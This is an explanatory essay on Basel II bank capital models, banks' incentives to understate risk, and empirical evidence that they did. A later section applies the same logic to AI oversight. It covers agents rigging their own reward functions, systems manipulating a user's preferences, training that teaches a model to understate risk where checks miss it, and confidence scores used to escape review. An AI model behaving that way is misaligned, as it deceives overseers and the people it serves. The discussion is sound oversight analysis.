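R, the correlation, runs from 24% for the safest companies to 12% for the riskiest, because when risky companies fail, it is more often due to their own circumstances. It is up to four percentage points lower for companies with annual sales below €50 million. The maturity adjustment allows for the chance that a borrower's credit quality will decline over the life of a longer loan. This matters more for safe borrowers, because their credit quality can decline further.

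The next table gives the formula's results for four PDs, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. The risk weights match those in an annex to Basel II. The last row applies these weights to a €10 billion portfolio.

| | PD 0.25% | PD 0.5% | PD 1% | PD 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 22.6% | 21.3% | 19.3% | 16.4% |
| Bad-year PD | 6.4% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 19.0% |
| LGD × (bad-year PD − PD) | 2.77% | 4.17% | 5.86% | 7.66% |
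| Maturity adjustment | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| K | 3.96% | 5.57% | 7.39% | 9.19% |
| Risk weight | 49.47% | 69.61% | 92.32% | 114.86% |
| Capital required | €396m | €557m | €739m | €919m |

Under the first Basel accord's flat weight for companies, this portfolio would have needed €800 million of capital whatever its quality. The formula gives about the same requirement for a PD of 1.3%, with less capital needed for safer borrowers and more for riskier ones.

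### What a lower estimate is worth

If the bank reports a PD of 0.5% instead of 1%, its requirement falls by €182 million, or about a quarter, although the loans are the same. The regulator's parts of the formula reduce this effect, because a lower PD raises both R and the maturity adjustment. If both stayed at their values for a PD of 1%, the risk weight would fall to 58% rather than 70%.

The loss of protection is larger than a quarter might suggest. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.5% on one-year loans, for which the maturity adjustment is 1, when the true PD is 1%. By the formula's own assumptions, losses would then exceed the bank's capital and provisions about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000. The Basel Committee chose the 99.9% level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates, but the level stays the same however far off a particular bank's estimates are.

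The reward for a small reduction is greatest where the PD is already low:

| Fall in the reported PD | Capital saved on €10 billion | Saved per 0.01 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | €180m | €1.8m |
| 1% to 0.5% | €182m | €3.6m |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | €161m | €6.4m |
| 0.10% to 0.05% | €80m | €16m |

Safe companies default mainly when the whole economy does badly, so the formula greatly increases their reported probabilities of default (PDs). The bad-year PD is about 26 times the reported PD when the reported PD is 0.25%, but less than 10 times when it is 2%. A change of 0.01 percentage points in the reported PD therefore affects the capital requirement more for safer companies. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2015), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks' models underpredicted defaults. They also point out that the formula's greater sensitivity at low PDs gives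 banks the strongest incentive to misreport the PDs of their safest borrowers.

An overseer would also find those estimates the hardest to dispute. Among 1,000 borrowers, a PD of 0.10% means one default a year on average, and a PD of 0.05% means one every two years. Basel II limits the problem by setting a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies and banks. At that minimum, the bank still needs €116 million of capital for the €10 billion portfolio, and improving its model can lower that figure only by changing another input.

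In the advanced version, the LGD is such an input. K is proportional to LGD, so a bank that lowers its estimate from 45% to 36% cuts its requirement by a fifth, or €148 million at a PD of 1%. Halving the LGD halves the requirement, whereas halving the PD from 1% cuts it by only a quarter. The formula also does not convert an average LGD into a bad-year one. The Committee considered adding a step to do this but decided that banks' methods were still changing too quickly for a single rule, so it told banks to estimate for themselves how much they would lose on a defaulted loan in a downturn. A bank that relies on data from good years can therefore understate the LGD, and the formula will not correct for it. Behn and colleagues found a wider gap between risk weights and actual losses under the advanced version, where banks had more discretion.

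Regulators set the correlations themselves in both versions. The Committee wanted each loan to need the same capital whichever portfolio it joined, because accounting for the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. As a result, a bank with all its loans in one industry gets the same capital requirement as a bank that spreads them widely, and supervisors have to deal with the concentration separately.

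The Basel Committee also reserved the right to multiply all IRB risk-weighted assets by a scaling factor, to keep the overall amount of capital roughly unchanged. Such a factor can make up for estimates that are too low on average, but it raises a cautious bank's requirement by the same percentage as that of a bank with optimistic models.

### The earlier model for trading risk

The 1996 rules for trading risk let banks do more of the calculation themselves. They used value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding over a given period. Regulators set the probability at 1% (a 99% confidence level) and the period at ten trading days. If a bank's value at risk is €5 million, it expects to lose more than that in only one out of 100 ten-day periods.

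McNamara and colleagues explain the method using RiskMetrics, a model that J.P. Morgan released in 1994 and that much of the industry adopted. Suppose a US company holds a bond in a foreign currency. It can lose money if interest rates rise or if the currency falls, and past prices show how large each loss might be. If the value at risk is €3 million for interest rates and €4 million for the currency, and the two always move together, the total is €7 million. If they are unrelated, the total is √(3² + 4²) = €5 million, because both losses seldom happen at once. The bank estimates the correlation itself, and its choice can change the total by more than a quarter.

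To calculate its capital requirement from value at risk, the bank averages its daily figures over the last 60 trading days and multiplies the average by at least three. If the previous day's figure is higher than the result, the bank uses that instead. Supervisors can raise the multiplier to as much as four when backtesting shows that a model has performed badly. The multiplier provides a margin for losses that recent prices do not reveal, but the requirement it produces is still proportional to the bank's estimate. With a multiplier of three, an average estimate of €5 million instead of €7 million lowers the requirement from €21 million to €15 million, the same two-sevenths reduction.

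### Why regulators wanted the banks' models

Banks know things about their borrowers that a regulator does not, such as how a company has used its overdraft or how often it has paid late. McNamara and colleagues write that regulators hoped a bank's own system would deal with its particular risks better than a blanket rule. According to Behn and colleagues, German supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time and often delayed approval until the bank had collected more data.

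Tying the requirement to risk also removes an incentive to lend to riskier companies. Under a flat 100% risk weight, a bank needs €8 of capital for a €100 loan whether the company's probability of default is 0.10% or 5%. The riskier company pays more interest, so the bank earns more on the same capital by lending to it. Under the Basel II formula, the bank needs €2.37 of capital for the safer loan and €11.99 for the riskier one. Behn and colleagues compare this to a pollution tax, in that banks that create more risk must hold more capital.

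Regulators also expected building models to improve banks' risk management, provided that banks used the results. OSFI accepts a bank's ratings only if they also play a part in decisions such as which loans to approve, not just in its capital reports. This "use test" gives a bank a reason to be accurate, since a bank that relied on default probabilities that were too low would charge risky borrowers too little. The test works less well if the bank can act on its real view of the risk elsewhere, for instance when it sets the interest rate.

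The Basel Committee also saw an advantage in banks measuring risk differently, because if they all used the same method, they might all make the same mistake and react to it together. McNamara and colleagues note that the Committee still considered excessive differences between banks' results harmful, because they undermine the credibility of capital ratios.

All these arguments depend on the bank reporting what it knows. Behn and colleagues accept that risk-sensitive rules would be better if regulators could see and enforce everything. But many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the private knowledge that makes a bank's estimate valuable also makes the estimate hard to check. A cruder rule may then work better than a precise one because supervisors can enforce it.

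### Machine learning inside a bank's model

A machine-learning model can now help to set a bank's capital requirement directly, if the bank uses it to produce the estimates that go into the formula. The requirement applies to the bank, not the model, but a change in the model's output moves this legal threshold. Machine learning could affect a large share of the requirements for credit risk. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the most important banks in the euro area, reported that internal models accounted for about 60% of those banks' risk-weighted assets for credit risk in June 2024 (ECB, 2025). Most of these models use older statistical methods.

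The effect of machine learning on a bank's capital requirement depends on where the bank uses it. *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for banks in the EU, covers three uses. In the core of a model, machine learning affects the estimated probability of default (PD) or loss given default (LGD). When banks use it to value collateral, it affects the LGD, to which the requirement is proportional. Banks can also use it in a "challenger" model to check the approved one, in which case it does not set the requirement itself. According to Deloitte's *Adoption of advanced machine learning techniques for IRB models*, most banks that responded to the EBA wanted to use machine learning to tell good borrowers from bad ones, mainly in PD models.

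Hurlin and Pérignon (2023), in *Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements*, weigh the prospect of more accurate risk measurement against the worry that opaque models could make the financial system less stable. The EBA report focuses on four practical difficulties: models that fit past data too closely, staff who lack the skills to judge them, results that nobody can explain, and uncertainty about which updates count as a change to the model. In a press release on the report, the EBA (2023) said that it was repeating the recommendations of its 2021 discussion paper, which are principles for prudent use. The binding rules are in EU banking law, which requires a bank's estimates to be plausible and intuitive and its inputs to form a reasonable basis for the prediction. EBA guidelines add that a bank should consult its business experts on whether the chosen risk factors make sense.

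The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025 and kept it in the current edition, *ECB guide to internal models* (2026). The guide explains how the ECB interprets the law and does not create new obligations. It uses "machine learning" to mean complex models with many parameters and limited explainability, which excludes logistic regression, a standard method for estimating PDs. A bank has to show that the gain in performance justifies the added complexity. It also needs tools that measure how much each risk factor contributes to the model's predictions overall, and how much the main factors contribute to any single prediction. The explanation must be good enough for staff to act on, for example by overriding a rating. The bank should treat very frequent overrides as a strong sign of a flaw in the model's design.

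Explanation tools can also be wrong, so the ECB wants the bank to document their weaknesses and review them at least once a year. Banks must also keep enough information for others to reproduce the model, including the starting values of any random numbers used in training. An overseer can then rerun the calculation instead of relying on the bank's description.

The guide warns of an error that can lower a requirement even when the bank's average PD is correct. A flexible model separates good borrowers from bad ones more sharply in its training data than it can among new borrowers. If the bank reuses those data to estimate the PDs, the figures may come out too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky. Because the risk-weight curve is steeper at low PDs, the two errors do not cancel out. Suppose half of a €10 billion portfolio has a true PD of 1% and the other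 half 2%:

| Model | Reported PDs | Average PD | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts everyone in one grade | 1.5% | 1.5% | €845m |
| Separates the halves correctly | 1% and 2% | 1.5% | €829m |
| Exaggerates the difference | 0.5% and 2.5% | 1.5% | €767m |

All three models predict the same total number of defaults, so a supervisor who compares only the totals cannot tell them apart. The first €16 million of the reduction reflects real knowledge about the borrowers, and the other €62 million comes from the error. The supervisor has to check defaults grade by grade to separate the two. The ECB also expects the bank to test the model on data that wasn't used to train it.

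Models that keep learning after approval can change gradually, a problem Feng and colleagues studied in medical software. The ECB generally treats a bank's first switch from a traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, which needs its permission. A bank that then lets the model update itself has to justify doing so and monitor how each update affects the results. It must stop material changes from taking effect automatically. It must also detect when a series of small automatic changes adds up to a material one, because banks may not legally split a large change into small ones. The ECB investigates and monitors approved models, but the bank is the first to judge whether its model has changed enough to need permission.

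## When to accept numbers from the party being judged

A bank's estimates contain information about its borrowers that a supervisor would otherwise lack, but using them gives the bank a reason to skew them in its favor. Economists have worked out when a bank would still report honestly, and computer scientists have asked a similar question about AI agents that learn their own goals.

### The deterrence condition

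Suppose a bank gains G by understating its risk. The supervisor catches it with probability q, and it then pays a penalty P. On average, understating the risk earns the bank G − q × P more than honesty does. A bank that cares only about its average profit therefore reports honestly when:

- q × P ≥ G

If a bank reports a PD of 0.5% for the €10 billion portfolio, whose true PD is 1%, it needs about €182 million less capital. It still has to fund the loans, so it replaces that capital with debt and gains only the difference in cost. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than debt, the bank saves about €9.1 million a year.

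| Chance of detection each year | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| 50% | €18m |
| 10% | €91m |
| 5% | €182m |
| 1% | €910m |

These figures depend on the assumed cost of capital. If the difference is two points instead of five, every penalty in the table falls by 60%. The figures also assume that the supervisor checks every year. If it checks once in five years and has a 10% chance of finding the problem when it does, the gain grows to about €46 million and the penalty has to be about €455 million.

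A supervisor cannot always impose the penalty the condition requires. After understating its risk, the bank has only €557 million of capital behind this portfolio. If the chance of detection is below about 1.6% a year, no fine the bank could pay out of that capital would deter it. The person who chooses the model may also escape the penalty, for instance a manager who collects a bonus and leaves before the next inspection.

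### A simple limit behind the reported risk

Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, finds that supervisors with little ability to identify or punish dishonest banks may need a leverage limit in addition to risk-based capital requirements. This limit sets a minimum ratio of capital to total assets and ignores risk. It makes honesty more attractive in two ways. Owners of a failing bank lose only their capital and leave any further losses to others, so they gain less from understating risk when they have more capital at stake. More capital also leaves the supervisor more to take if the bank is caught lying.

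A leverage limit of 6%, for example, would require €600 million for the €10 billion portfolio whatever PD the bank reported. Halving the reported PD would then save €139 million of capital, worth about €7 million a year, instead of €182 million. The bank would also have €600 million to pay a fine with. Together, these changes lower the smallest chance of detection at which a fine can work from about 1.6% to 1.2%. However, honest banks with safe loans would have to hold more capital. A bank whose borrowers really had a PD of 0.25% would need €600 million instead of €396 million.

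### Penalties that depend on losses

A supervisor may be able to penalise a bank without proving that it lied. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) analyses penalties for losses that would have been unlikely if the model the bank reported were right. The bank knows which of many possible models is correct and chooses which one to report. The supervisor knows only the possible models, but later sees how many borrowers default. The bank can also opt out of using its own model, so the scheme must leave an honest bank at least as well off as if it had opted out.

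Here is a simple case with two banks. Outside the scheme, the safe bank would earn €10 million and the risky one €9 million. The safe bank has low losses in 95% of years. The regulator offers two deals:

- A bank that reports low risk keeps €10.53 million if losses are low and nothing if they are high.
- A bank that reports high risk keeps €9 million either way.

The safe bank averages €10 million from the first deal, so it is willing to take part. If the risky bank has low losses in 80% of years, it would average only €8.42 million by claiming to be safe, which is less than it gets by telling the truth. But if it has low losses in 90% of years, the false claim would average €9.47 million, which is €0.47 million more than the truth. It will then lie unless getting the false model past the supervisor costs at least that much. Loss-based penalties therefore work well only when the competing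 models make clearly different predictions.

Risk models often differ mainly in the probability they assign to a disaster, because there are few past disasters to learn from. Colliard shows that this can make the penalty ineffective. A bank that reports a very optimistic model holds little capital, so it may fail before its losses are large enough to show that the model was wrong, and a supervisor cannot fine a bank that has nothing left. One solution is to rescue failing banks that had reported high risk, but not those that had reported low risk. If governments rule out rescues, they can require enough capital for a bank to survive until its losses would reveal a false report, or let risky banks keep extra profit as a reward for honesty.

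Without penalties, Colliard's best remedy is to make the requirement respond less to the reported risk. If halving the reported PD saved €91 million of capital instead of €182 million, the bank would gain about €4.6 million a year, and even a modest cost of getting a false model approved might outweigh that. The drawback is that the safest banks hold more capital than they should and the riskiest hold less.

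Colliard disagrees with Blum about leverage limits. In Blum's model, which has only two types of bank, a leverage limit has the same effect as making capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk. With many types, the limit constrains only the banks that report the lowest risk. Those banks lend less, so interest rates rise and lending becomes more profitable for the riskier, unconstrained banks. This gives them a stronger reason to pick optimistic models so that they can lend more.

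This argument depends on two assumptions. Colliard treats each bank's capital as fixed, so a tighter limit forces it to lend less. If banks could raise new capital cheaply, the effect on interest rates would presumably be weaker. Colliard also assumes that banks choose optimistic models deliberately. If they are making mistakes instead, a leverage limit gives protection without leading them to misreport. The model suggests a way to tell deliberate optimism from honest mistakes, which should not become more common when demand for loans rises or a bank runs short of capital.

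The published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* puts more weight on audits. It finds that a supervisor should make requirements somewhat less sensitive to risk to save on auditing costs. It also finds that a national supervisor may choose to tolerate biased models if it would have preferred requirements other than the international ones. A low chance of detection can therefore result from the overseer's own interests as well as from a lack of skill or staff.

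*Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (2004) argues that audits should concentrate on the banks that report the least risk, because these banks hold the least capital and a risky bank that lies would be among them. When an AI agent's confidence scores determine which work people review, the work it rates as safest receives the least scrutiny, which is the opposite of what the paper recommends for banks.

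### Why closer monitoring can produce less information

The deterrence condition takes the bank's knowledge as given, but a bank also decides how much to find out. Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), in *Regulating a model*, study a bank that can build several risk models and show the regulator only some of them. The bank cannot falsify a model's results, but it can choose not to build the model. The regulator decides whether to allow an investment based on what it sees.

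In their example, a bank owes $1 and has $1 in cash and some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that returns either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely states of the world:

| State | Project's chance of success | Average gain to everyone | Average gain to the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
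| 4 | 80% | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The owners and the regulator disagree only about state 2. The bank's other assets are worth little in that state, so if the project fails, the lenders bear most of the loss.

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, or a crude one that shows only whether it is state 1. If the regulator sees everything and the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator allows the project only in state 4, and the owners gain $0.15 on average (a quarter of $0.60). If the bank builds the crude model, the regulator allows the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because the average gain across the three is positive. The owners then gain $0.185, so they prefer the crude model.

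If the regulator promises not to look, the bank builds both models and shows only the crude one. It gets permission for states 2, 3 and 4, then uses the detailed model to avoid state 3, where its owners would lose money. Everyone is better off than under full monitoring. But the result reverses if the bank owes only $0.80, because its owners then gain less by leaving losses to the lenders:

| Bank's debt | Regulator monitors? | Model the regulator sees | Gain to owners | Gain to everyone |
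|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Yes | Crude | $0.185 | $0.05 |
| $1 | No | Crude | $0.205 | $0.10 |
| $0.80 | Yes | Detailed | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| $0.80 | No | Crude | $0.175 | $0.10 |

In the general model, the regulator chooses a probability of discovering everything the bank knows. Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a lot or very little from better information. A bank that gains a lot will build good models anyway. A bank that gains very little would build them only if the regulator hardly ever looked, and the regulator would then learn almost nothing from them. For banks in between, the regulator may do better by committing to look less often. This policy is hard to carry out because the regulator has to know roughly how much the bank values the information and must keep its promise even when looking would be useful.

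Penalties can also discourage a bank from finding out whether its investments are bad. If the regulator punishes a bank only for making an investment it knew was bad, the bank has a reason not to know. Penalizing every failed investment gives the bank a reason to learn more, but may also deter it from some good investments. An AI developer that had to disclose every safety test it ran would have a similar incentive to run fewer tests, unless the rules also specified which tests it must run.

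### Agents that learn their own goal

An AI agent can gain by influencing its own standard even if it never reports anything false. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function, the rule that scores their behaviour, while they are already trying to score well. They give the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. The child's two possible actions are to ask the mother or to ask the father. The banker's goal is easier to achieve and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. Whether the child can profit from the choice of parent depends on what the parents would say:

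| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

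A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, on average. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about those facts. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h has to be:

- P(R | h) = the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P(R | w) × P(w | h)

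The history appears only in the last term, which describes what the agent has learned about the world. In the second row of the table, the formula fails in a world where the parents disagree, because the goal then depends on which parent the child asks. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

An agent can sometimes gain by manipulating an unriggable process, and only an uninfluenceable process rules this out. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. The chance that its goal will be "white wins" is 50% whether or not it flips the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning,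 so the program flips the switch.

The deterrence condition applies to riggable agents too. In the third row, the child gains 9 by asking the mother instead of the father. If asking her carries a penalty of 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because it ends up with 9 rather than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Since detection is certain here, the penalty has to be at least 9 to deter the child.

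An agent may also avoid learning, much like the bank that builds only a crude model. In one of the paper's simulations, the agent moved around a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. It could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward function remained an equal mixture of the two goals. It therefore went straight for the money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own reward function but −0.1 by the doctor's, under which going straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

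Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent's goal is whatever somebody writes in a note an hour from now. The agent can benefit by writing the note itself, but not if the goal is what somebody wrote an hour ago, or what somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on. Both are fixed references, but the second can take account of new circumstances.

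The same idea could help with an alarm limit that follows an agent's recent behaviour. The overseer could run the originally approved version on a sample of today's tasks, in an isolated copy of the system. The limit would then be based on how many files that version deletes, rather than on the new agent's own record. It would rise if the company had gained customers, but carelessness by the new agent would not raise it. This method would work less well if the new agent's earlier actions had changed which tasks came in.

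Making the learning process uninfluenceable in this way requires designers to settle much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent may be able to influence those people.

### When the person doing the judging changes

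Even a perfectly fixed reference may be the wrong one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider AI systems that can change the personal preferences their reward depends on. Their model tracks both the state of the world and the person's state of mind. Each action can affect both, and a person may score the same action differently depending on their state of mind.

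In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially dislikes them, so he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. Three in a row total +100, and ten total +800. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

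Using Bob's original preferences throughout would remove the incentive to convert him. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would keep showing him the theories and could prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allows influence that seems undesirable or makes the system so cautious that it should do nothing in many situations.

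This is a harder problem than setting a bank's capital requirement, because a supervisor can eventually compare an estimated probability of default with actual defaults, but no later observation can show which version of Bob was right. An overseer who uses people's approval as a threshold therefore has to decide whose approval counts, and at what time, before the system can influence it. Carroll and colleagues do not think this makes useful assistants impossible, since people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

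### What can replace penalties for an AI system

A penalty deters someone who can foresee it and wants to avoid it. The prospect of losing money can deter a bank's shareholders, but an AI system has no money to lose. Switching the system off stops its current behaviour, but deters it only if it anticipates the shutdown and acts to prevent it. Developers have good reason not to build such a system, because it might also resist its overseers.

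Penalties do have a clear meaning in training, where they lower the score that training is meant to raise. The deterrence condition then applies to each kind of task separately. Suppose understating risk raises the score by 1, and a checker catches 20% of the cases in coding tasks but none in writing tasks. If the penalty is 10 points when caught, the average penalty for understating risk is 2 points in coding tasks, which outweighs the gain, and zero in writing tasks. If the system can distinguish the two kinds of task, training can teach it to be honest about risk in coding and to understate it in writing. A larger penalty would not help, because the checker would still catch no cases in writing tasks.

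After training, the overseer can limit how much a system gains by reporting a false number. A high confidence score might reduce the chance of human review from 100% to 20%, but never to zero. Engineers would then check a random sample of about 200 of every 1,000 high-scoring repairs. If 5% of the repairs were faulty, they would find about ten. An output floor likewise limits how much a bank gains from a low risk estimate.

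The overseer can also stop using the number. If the sampled repairs fail more often than their scores imply, the company can send every repair to an engineer until it has corrected the scores. This works whether the agent was gaming the check or was overconfident, and it doesn't require the agent to care about the consequences. But the company needs enough engineers to handle the extra work, or it will be tempted to keep using scores it knows are wrong.

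Fines still make sense for the company that develops or runs the system, because it has money to lose and can change how it uses the system's numbers. Fines should not depend only on what the company knew, because that would give it a reason to stop checking, as with Leitner and Yilmaz's bank.

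## Evidence that banks understated risk, and the case against it

Banks' incentive to understate risk doesn't prove that they did so. Nobody can observe a loan's true probability of default (PD), and a default on a loan that a bank called safe may just be bad luck. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where banks judged the same risk but had more or less to gain from understating it.

### The same German firm under two sets of rules

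German supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under its own models and others still under the standardised approach. It reported PDs for both, but only the PDs for loans under its own models affected its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to study the years 2008 to 2012, with data from the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and they made about half of the loans. The table covers only those 45 banks' loans.

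| | Under the bank's own model | Still under the standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loan observations | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average reported PD | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average risk weight under the model-based formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Estimated probabilities of default were about a third too low where they set the capital requirement and about a fifth too high where they didn't. The shortfall under the banks' own models appeared in all five years, through a recession and a recovery, and ranged from 0.3 percentage points in 2010 to 1.5 in 2008. Behn and colleagues had estimated it at 0.5 to 1 point in a 2015 draft.

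These averages could still mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under each set of rules. In Germany, a firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them, so both banks were predicting the same event. The PDs used to set capital were 29% lower than the others, and still 22% lower after allowing for some banks being more optimistic than others in a given year. For a typical borrower with a reported PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of 22% to 29% would raise the capital required for an unsecured €100 loan from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

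Comparing two PDs for the same firm cannot show which was wrong, because the firm defaults on both loans or on neither. On average, however, the PDs that set capital were too low and the others were somewhat too high, so part of the 22–29% gap may come from caution in estimating the second group.

Interest rates are further evidence of what the banks believed. The register does not record them, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and the total interest each firm paid. For the same firm in the same year, a loan under a bank's own model carried a rate one to two percentage points higher than a loan that was not. The researchers conclude that banks knew about the risk they had left out of their reports. That conclusion may be too strong, because the firm was equally likely to default whichever bank had lent to it, so the extra interest cannot be payment for a higher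 PD. It could reflect bargaining power or other loan terms, and the comparison rests on only 1,677 observations. Still, a bank that really thought a firm was safer than the firm's other lender did would probably charge less, and these banks charged more.

### Which loans had the largest gap

Behn and colleagues expected the largest gap among safe borrowers, because the risk-weight curve is steepest for them. They divided the loans covered by banks' own models into four equal groups by reported probability of default, then recalculated the capital requirement using the defaults that followed.

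| Reported PD | Actual defaults ÷ predicted defaults | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults | Capital missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 | €24.4bn |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 | €5.7bn |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 | €3.4bn |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 | €1.2bn |

The missing capital totals €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. Most of the missing capital is for the loans that looked safest.

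Honest, random mistakes would produce only part of this pattern. The group with the lowest PDs would include many loans whose PDs were too low by accident. But random mistakes would also make the PDs in the highest group too high on average, and those PDs were too low as well.

The safest group also shows why supervisors could miss the problem. It contained about 59,500 yearly observations, for which the banks' PDs implied roughly 36 defaults, but about 315 occurred. A supervisor who examines one model at one bank might see two defaults where the model predicted none, which is too few to conclude much. German supervisors also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans.

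### Banks that were short of capital

If banks understate risk to save capital, those with the least capital to spare should do it most. Behn and colleagues found this pattern among the German banks. For the same firm in the same year, banks with lower capital ratios tended to report a lower probability of default (PD). The PDs reported by the best-capitalised quarter of the sample were not too low.

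Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar relationship in the United States. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, and measured how far each bank's PD was from the median for the same loan. The data covered 15 large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. When a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower, its PDs were about 0.07 points lower relative to the other lenders'.

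Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, because a bank with little capital might be bolder or less competent than its peers. The relationship remained. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less, than for loans to listed ones. The PDs of poorly capitalised banks also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks were using information that their reported PDs left out to set interest rates.

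On average, only 2.4 of the study's fifteen banks reported on any one loan, so the "median" was often the midpoint between two lenders' estimates. The study also did not test the banks' PDs against actual defaults. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had a reason to develop favourable models. That is plausible, but the test is less direct because it relies on this assumption.

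*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) is a broader but less precise study, covering 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets (RWA) as a share of total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5%. For an average bank, that raises the capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

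RWA can also fall for innocent reasons, such as a bank moving into safer loans or the old weights having been too high. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loan, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, although data gaps had cut the sample to 148 yearly observations. The effect remained for weakly capitalised banks. It was also smaller in countries where outside auditors had stronger duties, and larger where supervisors oversaw many banks that used models. Mariathasan and Merrouche take this as a sign of manipulation, but stronger auditing would also reduce honest mistakes.

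Their evidence on failing banks is harder to explain away. Among banks that later collapsed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those not yet using their own models. It did not rise at banks already using their own models, and it fell at the weakly capitalised ones in that group.

### Trading losses larger than the reported risk

Trading allows a faster check on banks' risk estimates than lending does, because prices move every day. A bank reports a value at risk that its losses should exceed on only one day in 100. Days when losses exceed it are called "exceptions". A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average. This number shouldn't depend on how much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk.

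Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected number, but the rate rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 in 2007–2009, then fell to 0.15 afterwards. Banks therefore overstated their trading risk in calm years.

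The crisis surprised almost everyone, so a wave of exceptions is weak evidence that banks understated risk. But Begley and colleagues found that after a bank's capital fell, it had more exceptions than other banks in the same quarter and more than its own average. When equity was lower by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, bringing its total to about three times the usual number.

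Another test uses a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Banks with five exceptions may have slightly worse models than banks with four, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap.

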